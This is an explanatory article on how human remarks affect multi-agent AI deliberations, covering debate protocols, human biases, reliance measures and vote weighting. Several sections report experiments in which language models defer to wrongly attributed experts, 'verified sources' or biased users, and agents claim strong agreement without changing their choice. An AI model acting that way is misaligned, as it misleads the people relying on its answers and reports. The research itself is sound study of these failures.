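# Human interjection in multi-agent AI deliberation: what it changes in the agents, the person and the decision

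## What is a human interjection in an AI deliberation?

A human interjection is any contribution a person makes to a discussion among AI agents after it begins and before the agents settle on a result. An AI agent here is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) with a role, a memory of the discussion and a turn to speak or act. In a multi-agent deliberation, several agents see one another's answers over a number of rounds and may revise their own before reaching a joint result.

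Suppose a company asks three agents, one for finance, one for marketing and one for law, how to launch a product on a budget of 100 million. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In the second, they read each other's answers and converge on a staged launch with a lot of paid advertising. The chief executive, who has been reading along, then types that the budget is now 40 million. The agents have one round left to work out how much of their plan they can keep.

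This case adapts an example from *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026), in which four specialists had already agreed when the budget cut came. In that example, the cut rules out the advertising plan but doesn't affect the argument for regional partnerships or the legal conclusions that never depended on money. The executive's remark clearly changes what the agents do next. But she made it after watching three agents come to agree over two rounds, and she might have said something else if she had spoken first.

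### The rounds

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write out a common version of the procedure. In the starting round each agent receives the question *q* and answers it alone, with reasons. In every later round *t*, agent *i* receives the question again, together with its own previous answer and everyone else's, and generates a new response:

gᵢ(t) ~ lᵢ( q, oᵢ(t), gᵢ(t − 1) )

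Here lᵢ is the agent's language model, gᵢ is its response, and oᵢ(t) is the set of the other agents' responses from the previous round. The prompt tells the agent to use the others' reasoning as additional advice. After the last round, the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

The formula has no term for a person. An interjection after round two adds another input to round three. How the system passes that input to the agents and how much weight they give it is a separate technical question.

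The formula also shows that the meaning of the agents' agreement depends on when the person joins. If three agents give the same answer in the starting round, each reached it separately, but after two rounds, two of them may have simply adopted the third's answer. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups of three agents. On common-sense questions, every group scored lower after discussion than a plain vote on its first answers would have scored, while on school mathematics six of the ten groups improved. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the loss of independence comes from the procedure and would occur with any model.

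*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compares ways to end a discussion: voting, consensus (the agents have to agree on a solution) and a judge agent that picks the best solution. The protocol determines how much a person who joins late can affect the outcome. If three agents split two to one and the person has a vote, that vote can at most force a tie. Under a consensus rule that includes the person, a single objection from them prevents a decision. With a judge agent, the person's remark affects the decision only as far as it influences the judge.

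Some systems have no fixed rounds. In *DocuTeam* (2026), agents hold discussions around a document as it changes, and a moderator agent in the background chooses each next action. The agent whose turn it is can raise an issue, make, support or rebut a claim, or ask a question. A user can write at any moment. A message to a running discussion overrides the system's next planned action, and a message to a closed discussion reopens it with a new goal.

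### Timing and roles

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, sort human input by whether it comes before the agents start, while they work or after they finish. Interjections come in the middle phase. A person who sets the task has not seen any agent's opinion, so none can have swayed her. A person who reviews a finished result has seen everything but can only accept it, refuse it or send it back. Someone who joins midway has already taken in part of the discussion and can still change its direction. A remark that reopens a closed discussion, as in *DocuTeam*, also counts as an interjection, because the agents resume work in response.

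People interject in at least five capacities, and one person may move between them within a few minutes.

| Role | What the person contributes | In the launch case |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Order and direction | Tells the marketing agent to answer the legal agent's objection before anyone votes |
| Fact-checker | A correction or a source | Points out that a sales figure is two years old |
| Source of new constraints | A limit or priority the agents lacked | Cuts the budget to 40 million |
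| Voter | One judgement alongside the agents' own | Votes for regional partnerships |
| Final authority | A decision that replaces the agents' | Orders a regional launch against a two-to-one majority |

The roles in the table differ in whether the person can be wrong. The executive has the authority to set the budget, so agents that disputed her figure of 40 million would be malfunctioning. But when she says the sales figure is out of date, she is making a factual claim that the agents should check. Whether agents should heed the person therefore depends on the role, and an agent that always defers will fail to catch her mistakes when she acts as a fact-checker.

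Manivannan builds this difference into the software. The system keeps a map of claims, evidence and constraints, and a person can add, retract, replace, challenge or confirm an item. They can also change priorities, resolve an objection or override the recommendation. Confirming a claim records that the human accepts it but adds no evidence for it. Challenging a claim marks it as contested, which is weaker than marking it false. An override replaces the recommendation but leaves the unanswered objections on record. Manivannan tested the system on synthetic cases, with a program supplying the interventions, so the tests don't show how real people would use it.

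Who starts the exchange also matters. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), each agent in each round endorses another agent's solution, writes a new one or defers to a human expert. If it defers, the expert's answer becomes that agent's output and feeds into the next round. Training attaches a small penalty to deferring, larger than the penalty for writing a new solution, so that agents do not ask about everything. The expert speaks when an agent asks, whereas the executive spoke unasked because she knew something. If the expert waits to be asked, a mistake that all the agents share and none registers as uncertain may never reach the expert.

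### What the discussion does to the person

Three well-studied effects could shape what the executive says after two rounds of reading. All three are older than language models.

Researchers in aviation human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, first described automation bias, which takes two forms. An error of commission is following an automated recommendation against contrary evidence, as when the executive accepts the marketing agent's forecast although the sales report on her desk contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she overlooks an expired licence because the legal agent never mentioned it.

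In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right. When the aid stayed silent on six events, students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other events, the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. Blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors, since the students estimated its reliability at about 81%, below the actual 94%.

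The same students nonetheless did better overall with the aid, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 without it. Automation bias and a net benefit can occur together, so counting errors alone cannot settle whether a person should have the help. Skitka's aid was a single alarm system that nobody could talk to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more recent clinical work that finds both kinds of error among doctors, again with one AI at a time.

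Anchoring occurs when the first value, option or framing a person sees pulls her later judgement towards it. If the finance agent opens with 100 million, the executive's idea of a severe cut may be 70 million, when without that figure she would have said 40 million. The term comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Unlike automation bias, anchoring does not require trust in the source, since the wheel's number was plainly unrelated to the question. A person's own half-finished calculation can also act as an anchor.

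Conformity is movement towards a group's view. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two forms of it in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Under informational influence, a person takes the others' answers as evidence about the world. The executive, for example, drops her doubts because three agents are unlikely to all be wrong. Under normative influence, a person goes along to meet expectations or avoid standing apart. In this case the executive still has doubts, but she doesn't voice them because she doesn't want to be the one who breaks the agreement.

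Deutsch and Gerard had students match the lengths of lines after seeing three other participants, all fake, give the same wrong answer. Students working anonymously behind partitions made an average of 5.92 errors in the direction of the group. Students behind the same partitions who were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets averaged 12.47. The lines and the false answers were identical, so the extra errors seem to come from a sense of obligation to the group, which nearly half of the students in the prize condition mentioned without being asked.

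It is less obvious whether people feel obliged to go along with software. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisors. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another wrote of a majority among the AIs, "I felt I had to go along". The advisors gave separate predictions one after another without any discussion, so participants saw that the advisors agreed but did not watch them reach agreement.

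### Measuring reliance

To measure how far advice moves a person, an experimenter needs to know what the person thought before receiving it. Experimenters usually use the judge-advisor system, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on advice between humans. The "judge", the person receiving the advice, records a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and then records a final judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used a sequence of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also relied on novices, so their findings may not apply to chief executives.

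Overreliance is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions, the person is right on 60 at first, and the agents' joint answer is right on 70.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final judgement follows the AI | Final judgement goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 | 0 |
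| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The agents were wrong 30 times and the person ended up with their answer in 21 of those cases, so the overreliance rate is 70%. They were right 70 times and she rejected their answer in 5 of those, so the underreliance rate is about 7%. Her final score is 74, higher than both her score alone and the agents' score.

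In 15 of the 21 cases behind the 70% overreliance rate, she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) exclude such cases because, when the first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise defines reliance as the probability that the final choice is the AI's when the person's first judgement and the AI's advice differ. By that definition, her reliance is 26 of 40, or 65%. If we count only these disagreements, her overreliance falls to 6 of 15 (40%) and her underreliance rises to 5 of 25 (20%).

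Both counts are defensible. The narrow one isolates what the advice changed, but it excludes cases in which the agents' agreement led the person not to reconsider. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using the broad count, ten using the narrow one and two using a third scheme, so an overreliance rate from one study often can't be compared with a rate from another.

Agreement with the AI is easier to count, but it is misleading. In the table, it rises from 60 cases to 86, and the person gains 14 correct answers. A second person with the same first judgements could also switch to the agents' answer 26 times, but in 11 of the 25 cases where they were right and she was wrong, and in all 15 where they were wrong and she was right. Her agreement would also rise to 86, but her score would fall from 60 to 56. Agreement also depends on the agents' accuracy. A person who could always tell good advice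 from bad would agree with these agents 70 times. If the agents were right on 90 questions, she would agree 90 times, only because their advice was better. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, agreement on predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend was 80% with one advisor and 85% with five, but no other measure of reliance rose significantly, and they declined to interpret the increase as greater reliance.

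Judge-advisor experiments fit a live deliberation imperfectly, because writing down a first judgement itself affects how far others sway a person. When Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students wrote down their own answers before seeing the others', on sheets that nobody would collect, their errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37. An executive who reads along for two rounds has usually written nothing, so the experiments may well understate how far the agents have moved her.

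The other difficulty is that in a live discussion the advice changes too. Suppose the executive mentions after round two that she leans towards regional partnerships, and in round three all three agents recommend them. A judge-advisor table would record perfect agreement, but the agents might be giving good advice or just repeating her opinion. Telling these apart means recording both her view and the agents' answers before and after she speaks, because she influences the agents through her remark and they influence her through what she read before making it. Judge-advisor experiments fix what the AI says and observe the person, while tests like Manivannan's script what the human says and observe the agents, so each captures influence in only one direction.

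## How does a human remark enter the discussion, and do the agents heed it?

When the executive types that the budget is now 40 million, her words reach the agents only as text that a program places in their next prompts. The three main methods are to add the remark to a shared transcript, pass it to a moderator agent that decides who speaks next, or convert it into edits to a map of the argument. With a transcript, the remark's effect depends almost entirely on how readily the agents go along with a human, whereas with a map, ordinary code produces part of the effect before any agent responds.

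### Adding the remark to a transcript

*Tipping the Balance* (Triem, 2024), a master's thesis on AI agents debating court cases, uses the simplest method. A program keeps a running text that starts with the facts of the case. In each round it sends the whole text to every agent and adds their opinions to the end, each labeled "AI Judge". It adds a human opinion the same way, labeled "Human Judge", and the agents read it in the next round before writing again. How much weight they give it relative to each other's opinions depends on the model's training and on details such as the wording and the label, because the procedure doesn't set any weights.

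The transcript also keeps everything that the remark has made obsolete. After the budget cut, the agents in the launch case still read two rounds of argument for a plan that costs 100 million, and nothing marks which of those arguments depend on the money. Manivannan objects that the agents are therefore not guaranteed to revisit every conclusion that rested on the old budget. Restarting the discussion would fix that, but it would waste the work already done. It may also change conclusions unrelated to the budget, because a language model's output varies from run to run.

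### Going through a moderator

*DocuTeam* puts a moderator agent between the person and the other agents. Its discussions run in a loop:

1. The system infers from the document and the request what the user wants, and sets a goal.
2. The moderator reads the discussion, the goal and the current document. It then names the next speaker, asks the user a question or closes the discussion.
3. The chosen agent speaks, following the moderator's instruction.
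4. Every agent updates its long-term memory with the main points, including those from the user's messages.

A message from the user sends the loop back to step 2. If the executive cuts the budget, the moderator might call on the finance agent to recost the plan, or ask the executive whether the 40 million has to cover salaries. The obvious weakness is that the response depends on how one model interprets the remark. If the moderator calls on the legal agent instead, the advertising plan may remain unchanged for another turn. To limit cost and delay, the developers ran the moderator on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and kept the newer gpt-5-mini for the agents that speak. Users can also steer the discussion without arguing, by adding or removing an agent.

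Twenty people improved draft event plans using both *DocuTeam* and a plainer version with the same discussion engine, in which they had to start and direct every discussion themselves. They sent an average of 2.7 steering messages with *DocuTeam* and 5.0 with the plainer version. Participants said they had less to explain with *DocuTeam* because the agents were already looking at the part of the document the user was working on. Two experienced event planners, who didn't know which system each plan came from, rated the *DocuTeam* plans as more novel, relevant and specific, but no more workable.

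This is the only experiment discussed here in which live people joined live discussions among several agents. The researchers did not evaluate the discussion engine itself. Their study shows how often people spoke up, but not whether the agents did what they asked.

### Interrupting in mid-message

In most debate systems, nobody can correct a speaker until the whole message is out. By then, the speaker may have built a long explanation on a false premise in the first sentence. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) lets three agents interrupt mid-message. Its program reveals a message one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener chooses to keep listening or to interrupt, and gives an urgency score from 0 to 9. The interrupter with the highest score takes over, and the program discards the rest of the message.

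A test of interruption used 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with two agents wrong and one right at the start of each debate. When agents could interrupt, the final majority was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% under a fixed speaking order and 43.7% when agents could bid for turns but not interrupt. In 15.2% of interruptions, an agent with the right answer brought at least one listener over to it, while in 7.1% an agent with a wrong answer pulled a listener away from the right one. Between 300 and 349 tokens (words or parts of words) into a debate limited to 500, interrupters who were wrong succeeded more often than those who were right.

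All the interrupters were AI agents running on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The results are a reason to let a person correct a false premise early, but they don't show what happens when a person does.

### Editing a map of the argument

In Manivannan's BoardroomAI, the transcript is only a view of an underlying graph of typed items (nodes) joined by typed links (edges). A node can be a piece of evidence, an assumption, a hard or soft constraint, a claim, an objection, an alternative, a risk, a question, an intermediate conclusion or a decision. Each node also has a status, such as active, weakened, contested, stale or superseded. Evidence needs a source, and agents cannot turn a claim into evidence just by repeating it.

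The edges determine what happens to a node when something it depends on changes. The examples below are invented to fit the launch case.

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| requires | A premise the justification cannot do without | The advertising plan requires 100 million |
| supports | Backing whose loss affects only the justifications that use it | A sales forecast supports a national launch |
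| derives | A record of the rule, tool or source behind an item | A cost total derives from a spreadsheet |
| rebuts | An incompatible conclusion, which makes the other one contested | "Demand is regional" rebuts "demand is national" |
| undercuts | An attack on a step of reasoning | "The survey covered one city" undercuts the step from the survey to national demand |
| supersedes | A replacement that keeps the old version on record | 40 million supersedes 100 million |
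| answers | A reply to a question or objection | A new licence answers the legal agent's objection |
| requiresHuman | A block on any recommendation until a person decides or defers | Whether to accept a risk to the company's reputation |

Each derived claim *v* carries a list of justifications, J₁ to Jₘ. A justification is a minimal set of premises that is enough on its own. The claim stays supported as long as at least one of them holds:

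supported(v) = ok(J₁) or ok(J₂) or … or ok(Jₘ)

ok(J) = every premise in J is active, and nothing undercuts J

A claim becomes weakened if some of its justifications fail and stale if all of them do. A rebuttal normally only makes the claim contested, so a majority of agents can't silently delete a minority's objection.

Suppose the claim "we can launch this year" has two justifications. One combines the budget of 100 million with the forecast for paid advertising, and the other combines signed regional partners with their promise to pay for distribution. When the executive types the new budget of 40 million, a parser proposes an edit and prompts her to confirm it if its scope is unclear. The edit deactivates the node for 100 million, adds one for 40 million and joins them with a "supersedes" edge.

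The program then visits each node that depends on the budget and recomputes the node's content, status, surviving justifications and active objections. If any of these has changed, the program goes on to the nodes that depend on that node. Otherwise, it stops following that path. The launch claim loses one justification and keeps the other, so it is weakened but still stands. The advertising plan had no justification without the old budget, so it goes stale. The legal conclusions have no link to the budget, so the program never reaches them.

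Finally, the program calls back only the specialists whose work needs fixing, and logs what changed and why. If the edit alters the overall goal, affects too much of the graph or reaches links that look unreliable, the whole panel starts again.

With this design, the agents can't keep planning for 100 million, whatever they think of the cut. The last step discards every alternative that breaks a hard constraint, then scores the rest without counting the agents' votes.

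Manivannan first tested how changes spread through 600 computer-generated graphs, without using a language model. In every case, the program found the same affected nodes as a full recomputation, while inspecting an average of 14.59% of the nodes. Following every link downstream from the change required inspecting 59.78%, and on average only about a tenth of the nodes flagged that way were affected.

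The perfect score was achieved on a graph with no missing links. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links at random, the program found 90.55% of the affected nodes, and it found all of them in only 60.42% of cases. In a real meeting, agents would have to declare those links as they talked, and nobody yet knows how many they would miss.

In the second test, language-model agents worked on 12 invented business cases, with a change revealed partway through each. Selective repair preserved every conclusion that should have survived, but it produced a valid new decision in only six cases. It abstained in the other six because the agents received the affected items without all the constraints and criteria they needed to justify a choice. A single agent and two kinds of full restart reached valid decisions in all 12. Selective repair still recomputed 62.11% of the items, so it saved less work than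 the graph tests might suggest.

Neither test included human subjects or gave the parser an ambiguous sentence to interpret. On this evidence, a team that needs a decision after a budget cut would do better to restart the discussion than to rely on selective repair.

### What happened when a "human judge" joined

The executive sets the budget, but when a person offers an opinion, the agents have to decide how much weight to give it. Triem's experiment was an early attempt to measure this. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

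The agents played appellate judges in five real US cases about healthcare and privacy, one of them about a doctor who filmed patients without their explicit consent. Over three rounds they debated whether to affirm the lower court's decision. Triem ran 100 debates among three agents, 100 between two agents and a "Human Judge", and 100 in which a single model wrote all three parts. Triem scripted the human judge's remarks in advance, with no live participant, using excerpts from the published opinions in each case with identifying details removed. Half the excerpts argued for affirming and half against. Triem then labelled the position in every contribution by hand.

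An agent could change its position twice in a debate, once after each of the first two rounds. Over 100 debates with a human judge, the two agents changed position in 43 of 400 opportunities, or about 11%, and often mentioned the human's opinion as a reason. Without the human judge, three agents changed position in 23 of about 600 opportunities, or about 4%. Triem concluded that the agents gave human input more weight than each other's, but only a little more, since they still kept their position about nine times out of ten.

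The gap between 11% and 4% may have nothing to do with the label "human". The human judge's text came from real federal judges, who reason in detail and cite precedents, while GPT-3.5 wrote everything else. Isolating the label's effect would require presenting the same words once as a human's and once as an agent's. The panels with a human judge probably also had more disagreement, since the all-AI panels tended to settle on the same view from the start, whereas half of the human excerpts argued against affirming. An agent that meets more dissent has more occasions to change its mind, whoever the dissenter is. Unlike a person in the room, the excerpts also couldn't respond to anything the agents had said.

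Much newer models show the same stubbornness. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had several of them, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, an agent ended with the option it had picked at the start. The agreement that agents reported varied far more. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for agents told to attack. No human took part, but the finding matters to the executive because an agent that writes "I strongly agree" may not have changed its choice at all.

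### Agents that change their answers anyway

Even when an agent really changes its answer, it may not be responding to the remark. An agent can change its answer simply because the program asks it again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions alone. The questions on which they disagreed gave 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. Starting from its first answer, each agent then answered again in three separate runs, one with no information about the others, one with the others' answers, and one with their answers and reasons.

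With no peer input, 37% of the pairs changed. When agents could see their peers' answers, 46.85% changed, but more than half of those had also changed without peer input, so the second run alone would have made peer influence look much larger. Among the pairs that had stayed the same without peer input, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer once the agent could see the others' answers.

The size of this background effect depends heavily on the model and the wording. On the same set of questions, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. In a test on a different set, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt only asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to reconsider. So if the executive asks "are you sure?" and a third of the agents' answers change, being asked to answer again may account for all of those changes.

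A change of this kind can even look like a benefit. The agents' majority vote was right on 76.22% of all the questions at first, and on 77.35% after they either reconsidered alone or read each other's full reasoning. If a person had interjected just before such a gain, they could easily have taken credit for it.

To measure the effect of a human remark, an experimenter has to run the discussion twice from the same point, once with the remark and once with only a request to continue. Triem's all-AI debates are only a partial control, because they had a different number of agents and a different mix of opinions. Still, GPT-3.5 agents rarely changed their minds without the human judge, so spontaneous changes probably can't explain most of the 11%.

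Hao and colleagues also varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% when none did, 14.0% when one did and 61.2% when two did. A person who tries to correct a panel of agreeing agents is in the position of the single correct peer. If agents treated her like any other peer, she would usually fail. Whether they do depends on how much the label adds to her influence.

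### The label and the words

Several experiments from 2026, none involving a live person, keep a message's wording fixed and change only its stated source. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave agents the same mistaken draft under different labels. gpt-4o-mini switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 26.6% of cases when the draft was attributed to a "teammate", 25.0% when it was attributed to an "unverified tool", and 28.1% when it had no label. Without a draft, the rate was 1.6%. A warning that the evidence took precedence over the draft made no clear difference. A newer model, kimi-k2.6, switched to the wrong answer in only 4.3% to 8.6% of cases, but again the label made no significant difference. The experiment did not test a "human" label.

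In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that the influence of identical text on an agent changed substantially when they presented it as the agent's own earlier words instead of another agent's. Both of these sources are AI, so the comparison doesn't show whether attributing the text to a human would change its influence.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested most directly whether models follow an answer more often when it is attributed to humans. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts" with the answer those experts had supposedly given. Other versions attributed the answer to nine friends or nine other language models. On reading-comprehension questions, the models gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time when it was attributed to experts and 16.0% when it was attributed to language models.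 Friends had about the same influence as language models.

Bajaj and Tiganj then tested how language models respond when one human and one language model disagree. When the human was an expert, the tested models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they moved towards the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, the figure was only 28% to 40%. The models therefore seem to give a lot of weight to claimed expertise and little to the mere fact that a speaker is human.

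Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found the same deference to experts in newer models. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added one sentence crediting a wrong option to some source, and counted how often the model switched to that option.

| Model | Subject expert | Most people | Student | Another AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
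| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |

The smaller numbers should be interpreted with caution. The student was said to have "guessed" an answer while the other sources "chose" one, so the wording differed as well as the source. The researchers also did not report how often a model would have switched to the same option after an irrelevant sentence, a control that Hao and colleagues show is necessary. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, which may make them easier to sway than agents that argue at length. But in most of the models, the gap between experts and everyone else is too large for these problems to explain.

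Deferring to experts can be reasonable. When the expert in the prompt was right, the models answered 84.9% of questions correctly, compared with 49.2% when the prompt mentioned no source. An unsupported statement that an expert chose an option is still some evidence for it, and the agents couldn't check whether the expert existed. These results don't show whether hints from real people improve a group's answer, since real people are right at different rates from scripted ones.

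These results seem to conflict with the finding that labels made no difference to the mistaken draft. The difference may be that the draft contained an analysis the agent could follow, while the other experiments gave only a verdict and a source. Without reasons to weigh, a model has little but the source to go on. This is a guess, because the draft experiment didn't include an "expert" label. If it is right, the executive's job title will matter most when she gives no reasons.

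Models' preferences between human and algorithmic sources can also change from one generation to the next. For *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models in mid-2024 how much they trusted human experts and algorithms at various tasks. The models gave the humans higher ratings. But when they saw ten past predictions from each and had to bet on one, they mostly chose the algorithm, and several did so even when the human had the better record. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These were much better at betting on the source with the stronger record, and their stated trust favoured algorithms more often than the older models' had. A company that tests how its agents respond to human remarks would have to repeat the test whenever it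 changes the model.

### When the human is wrong

If every agent defers to a person who is wrong, the discussion won't catch the mistake.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how far a mistaken person can mislead a model, using 1,273 cases from a medical exam question set. In each case, a simulated patient described the symptoms to a model over three rounds of conversation, and the model then chose one of four answers, such as a diagnosis. The patient either gave a balanced account or had settled on a wrong answer, stressing whatever fitted it and playing down the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with the balanced patient to 73.8% with the biased one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the rate expected from random guessing. Across the six models tested, accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 percentage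 points.

Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, and treat this as a sign of conformity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match the patient's choice a third of the time, and the researchers had deliberately picked a plausible one. The loss of accuracy is better evidence that the patient misled the models, but it may have two causes. A model may defer to the patient's conclusion, or it may reason correctly from a slanted account.

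The patient in this study was also an AI, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. Each model worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether other agents would have noticed the slant or adopted the first agent's mistake.

How a mistaken remark reaches the agents may matter as much as who makes it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answers either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert in the field. When the wrong answers came from the verified source, seven of the eight models tested changed 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The user's claim had a smaller effect in most of them.

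Deference to users and deference to sources also seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern of internal activity linked to each and removed one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by about 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by about 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong user by about 42 points and with a wrong source by about 11. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as likely to defer to a document.

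If the executive supplies a wrong sales figure, it could therefore do more damage in a file that the system presents as verified than in a chat message. BoardroomAI's rule that evidence must come with a source wouldn't prevent this, because an outdated report has a source too. The system would also need to record that she, not the report, vouches for the figure being current.

Zuo and colleagues added warnings to the models' prompts, telling them to look out for biased statements, consider all relevant medical aspects, or separate objective facts from the patient's opinions, but the gains were small and inconsistent. It worked better to have one model talk to the patient and another, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. This raised accuracy with the biased patient by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models. Some of that gain probably came from using a better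 model, since o1-mini was built for step-by-step reasoning and most of the models it replaced were not. A panel of agents could divide the work in the same way by leaving the final decision to an agent that has not been talking to the human.

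## When does a human hint or vote improve the group's answer?

A human vote helps when it settles questions the agents disagree on, and the person is right about those questions more often than the method that would otherwise settle them. How much it helps depends on how often the agents disagree, which is less often than you would expect from the number of agents.

### The arithmetic of a split vote

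Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the regional partners will sign before the launch. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In the other 32% they disagree, so exactly one is right.

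If a coin toss settles the agents' disagreements, the pair scores 64 + 16 = 80%, no better than one agent alone. If the executive settles them instead, the score rises to 64 + 0.65 × 32 = 84.8%, even though she is right only 65% of the time, less often than either agent. If she overrules the agents on every question, the score falls to her own 65%.

The calculation assumes that she is still right 65% of the time on the questions that split the agents. Those questions are probably harder than average, and if she is right on only half of them, she does no better than the coin. The calculation also assumes that she makes up her own mind. If she sides with the finance agent whenever the two agents disagree, she is right on half of the splits and the score falls to 80%. If she does so on half of the splits, the score is 82.4%. Someone who has just read two rounds of argument could easily copy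 an agent without noticing.

Letting the human break ties is good advice only for real ties, not for the two-to-one splits that become possible with a third agent. Three independent agents who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in 89.6% of cases. They split two to one in 48% of cases, and the majority is right in four-fifths of those. If an executive decided all of these splits herself and was right on 65% of them, the group's accuracy would fall from 89.6% to 82.4%.

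### How much should her vote count?

The best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is the log-odds of being right:

w = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The group adds up the weights of the votes for each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. No other rule picks the right answer more often if the voters are independent, their accuracies are known, and both answers are equally likely to be right before the vote.

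Each agent gets a weight of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and the executive gets ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. Two agents who agree outweigh her with a combined 2.77, but if they split, their weights cancel out and her vote decides the answer. If three agents split two to one, the majority leads by 1.39, so her vote can't change the result. She would have to be right more than 94% of the time to overrule two agreeing agents, because the odds that they are right are 64 to 4, or 16 to 1.

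Her accuracy varies by question, so her inside information deserves much more weight than her hunch. If one of the partners rang her this morning to say that the deal is off, she may be 99% likely to be right about this one. Her weight is then 4.60, enough to overrule three agreeing agents, whose combined weight is 4.16. In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and a person who feels 99% sure may be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

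### Agents that make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption here is that the agents' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the second agent copies the first on some share of questions and answers the rest independently. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation between their errors equals the share copied.

| Share copied | Both right | Both wrong | Split | Score if the executive settles splits |
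|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 76.0% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 81.2% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 80.0% |

As the correlation rises, she has fewer splits to settle, and more of the remaining mistakes are ones on which the agents agree.

Real models sit near the second row. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *r* the average correlation:

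n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

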